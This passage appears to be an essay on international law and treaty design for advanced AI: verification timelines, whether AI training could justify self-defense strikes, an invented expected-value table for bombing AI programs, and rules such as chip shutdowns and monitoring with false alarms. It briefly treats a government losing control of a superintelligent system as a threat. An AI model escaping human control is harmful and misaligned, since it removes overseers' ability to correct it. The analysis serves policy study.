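Automated AI research is harder to time, because the dangerous step may be a discovery rather than a long computation. As Brundage says, nobody knows yet how long that step would take. In September 2025 he forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and AI research is computer work. In late November 2026 Kimpson was still testing verification on a single chip. If the forecast is about right, the danger could arrive before inspectors have reliable equipment.

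Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programs with Matthew Fuhrmann, argues in the 2025 collection that a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to advanced AI would invite miscalculation, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Brundage replies in effect that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. A long period of uncertainty would also give governments many occasions to decide that this was their last chance to strike.

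Nuclear diplomacy has been too slow for most of these timetables. In the time the Board took to refer Iran after its 2025 finding, a center with 10,000 chips could have completed more than a hundred training runs that the lower limit forbids.

### Whether building an AI system could be an armed attack

Under existing law, a country's training of an AI model almost certainly does not justify a strike in self-defense. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack, and in the Nicaragua case the International Court of Justice held that even supplying weapons to another country's rebels was not one. Training a model at home is further from an attack than that. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that international law has left the development of disruptive military technology largely to defense contractors and military commanders, and wants new rules for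 the period before a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer yes for a project aimed at total dominance, but concede in the same AI Frontiers article that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. *Article XII*, a draft treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same claim to self-defense as MIRI's draft. It would have its members declare that superintelligence built "anywhere on earth" threatens them all.

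The legal case for a strike is strongest if the builder intends to disarm its rivals and is about to do so. It is much weaker in the scenario that worries MIRI most, where a government builds superintelligence for peaceful reasons and loses control of it. Schmitt's version of the last-chance test requires a decision to attack, and a government heading for an accident has made no such decision. A separate legal plea of necessity covers some emergencies that nobody intended, but it can't excuse breaking a peremptory norm such as the ban on aggression. The legal position would change if the system began to do damage abroad on the scale of a bombing, but MIRI's view is that it would be too late by then.

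Once a war has started, the rules are looser. A data center becomes a lawful target if armed forces use it or will use it and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. According to Just Security, having once trained a military AI system isn't enough, and an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Buzatu points out that outsiders can rarely tell what a commercial data center is doing at a particular moment. A government that wanted to destroy an AI project might therefore find it easier to claim that a war was already under way, as Israel and the United States did over Iran.

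### The worked example with AI values

Under the earlier test, a strike is worthwhile if (1 − e)q + ec − s > K. For AI, q, c and s are chances of a disaster caused by a rival's AI instead of chances of a bomb. The values below are again invented and are not estimates for any country.

The AI estimate keeps q at 0.6 and c at 0.1 but lowers e, the chance that collective enforcement works, to 0.1 because the leading powers have vetoes. With these values, waiting leaves a 55% chance of disaster. The estimate uses a range of 0.3 to 0.5 for s because developers can copy models and move their work.

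The cost now has two parts. Let the ordinary harm of the attack be 0.05, the lowest figure in the earlier table. Add n, the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war, multiplied by H, the harm of that war as a multiple of the harm of the AI disaster. The strike pays only if:

0.55 − s > 0.05 + nH

The table shows how large n can be before the strike stops paying.

| Chance of disaster after a strike (s) | Nuclear war half as bad (H = 0.5) | Equally bad (H = 1) | Five times as bad (H = 5) |
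|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.5 | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

The Security Council veto makes a strike on an AI program look better because waiting for the Council is less likely to help, but nuclear weapons and surviving copies of the AI weaken the case. If bombing lowers the chance of disaster by only five percentage points, the non-nuclear harm cancels the benefit even without counting the risk of nuclear war.

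As in the argument over Yudkowsky's airstrikes, much depends on which disaster one fears. Someone who expects extinction will choose a low H, and someone who mainly fears a rival's dominance will choose a high one. If the target country couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons and had no ally that would, n is close to zero, and on these figures a strike is worthwhile whenever s is below 0.5. The targets Israel has bombed were of this kind. A government could misuse this result, because it makes the case for force strongest against countries too weak to deter it.

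### Rules an AI agreement could borrow

Koopmanschap and Barten cover how to detect a violation but not how governments should respond to one. The nuclear record is mostly about responses, and it suggests four rules, each with a serious drawback.

Governments could agree on the consequences before anyone breaks the rules. Without such an agreement, the response can be slow, as the Council's was to North Korea. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, includes one automatic consequence. Operators must switch off chips if inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing. This resembles Goldschmidt's standing resolution but works faster, because chips can't train anything while they are switched off.

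Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could reduce the number by looking for the same signal on many chips, since large training runs use many chips together. Even then, no sensible government would let one alarm shut down a data center, so someone would have to review the alarms. A reviewer who knows that a finding will have serious consequences may hesitate to make one, as the IAEA's Board did.

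The agreement could also provide for a response in steps, starting with questions and inspections, then cutting power, removing chips and imposing sanctions. This gives an honest government a chance to explain itself and makes the early measures easier to agree on, but it also gives a cheating government more time. MIRI's draft allows five days for an explanation, while a site with 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ calculations in three days. Inspectors could cut the power while they investigated, but an innocent company would then lose days of business, and a rival could file complaints just to cause that loss.

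A violator should not be able to block the decision. In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council begins with only the United States and China, so excluding either one when it is accused would leave its main rival as the sole judge. Other members would have to hold the deciding votes, and the two powers might then refuse to join. States may also disobey a rule that nobody can block, as Russia and China did after snapback.

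In the 2025 collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose bypassing the Council with an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. The cartel would set standards for separating military AI from civilian AI and exclude those who ignored the standards. Companies would have a commercial reason to comply, and no single government could veto their customers' choices. But a cartel can also use safety rules to keep out competitors, and excluding either the United States or China would leave much of the world's AI outside the rules.

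Finally, the members could promise not to attack any site that inspectors can enter. Iran's refusal to open its tunnels suggests why such a promise would be useful. India and Pakistan have kept a similar one, and the United States and China, like them, each have sites the other could hit. The promise could lapse as soon as a government expelled the inspectors or reconnected chips it had agreed to switch off. Mueller would add rewards, such as shared technology, to make keeping the peace more attractive than attacking.

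A cheat could use the same promise for protection, keeping inspectors busy in one hall while its engineers worked in another. Members would also give up the right to strike an inspected site even if the danger were real and imminent. If they kept an exception for emergencies, each government would again decide for itself what counted as one, and data center owners would again have a reason to hide their sites.
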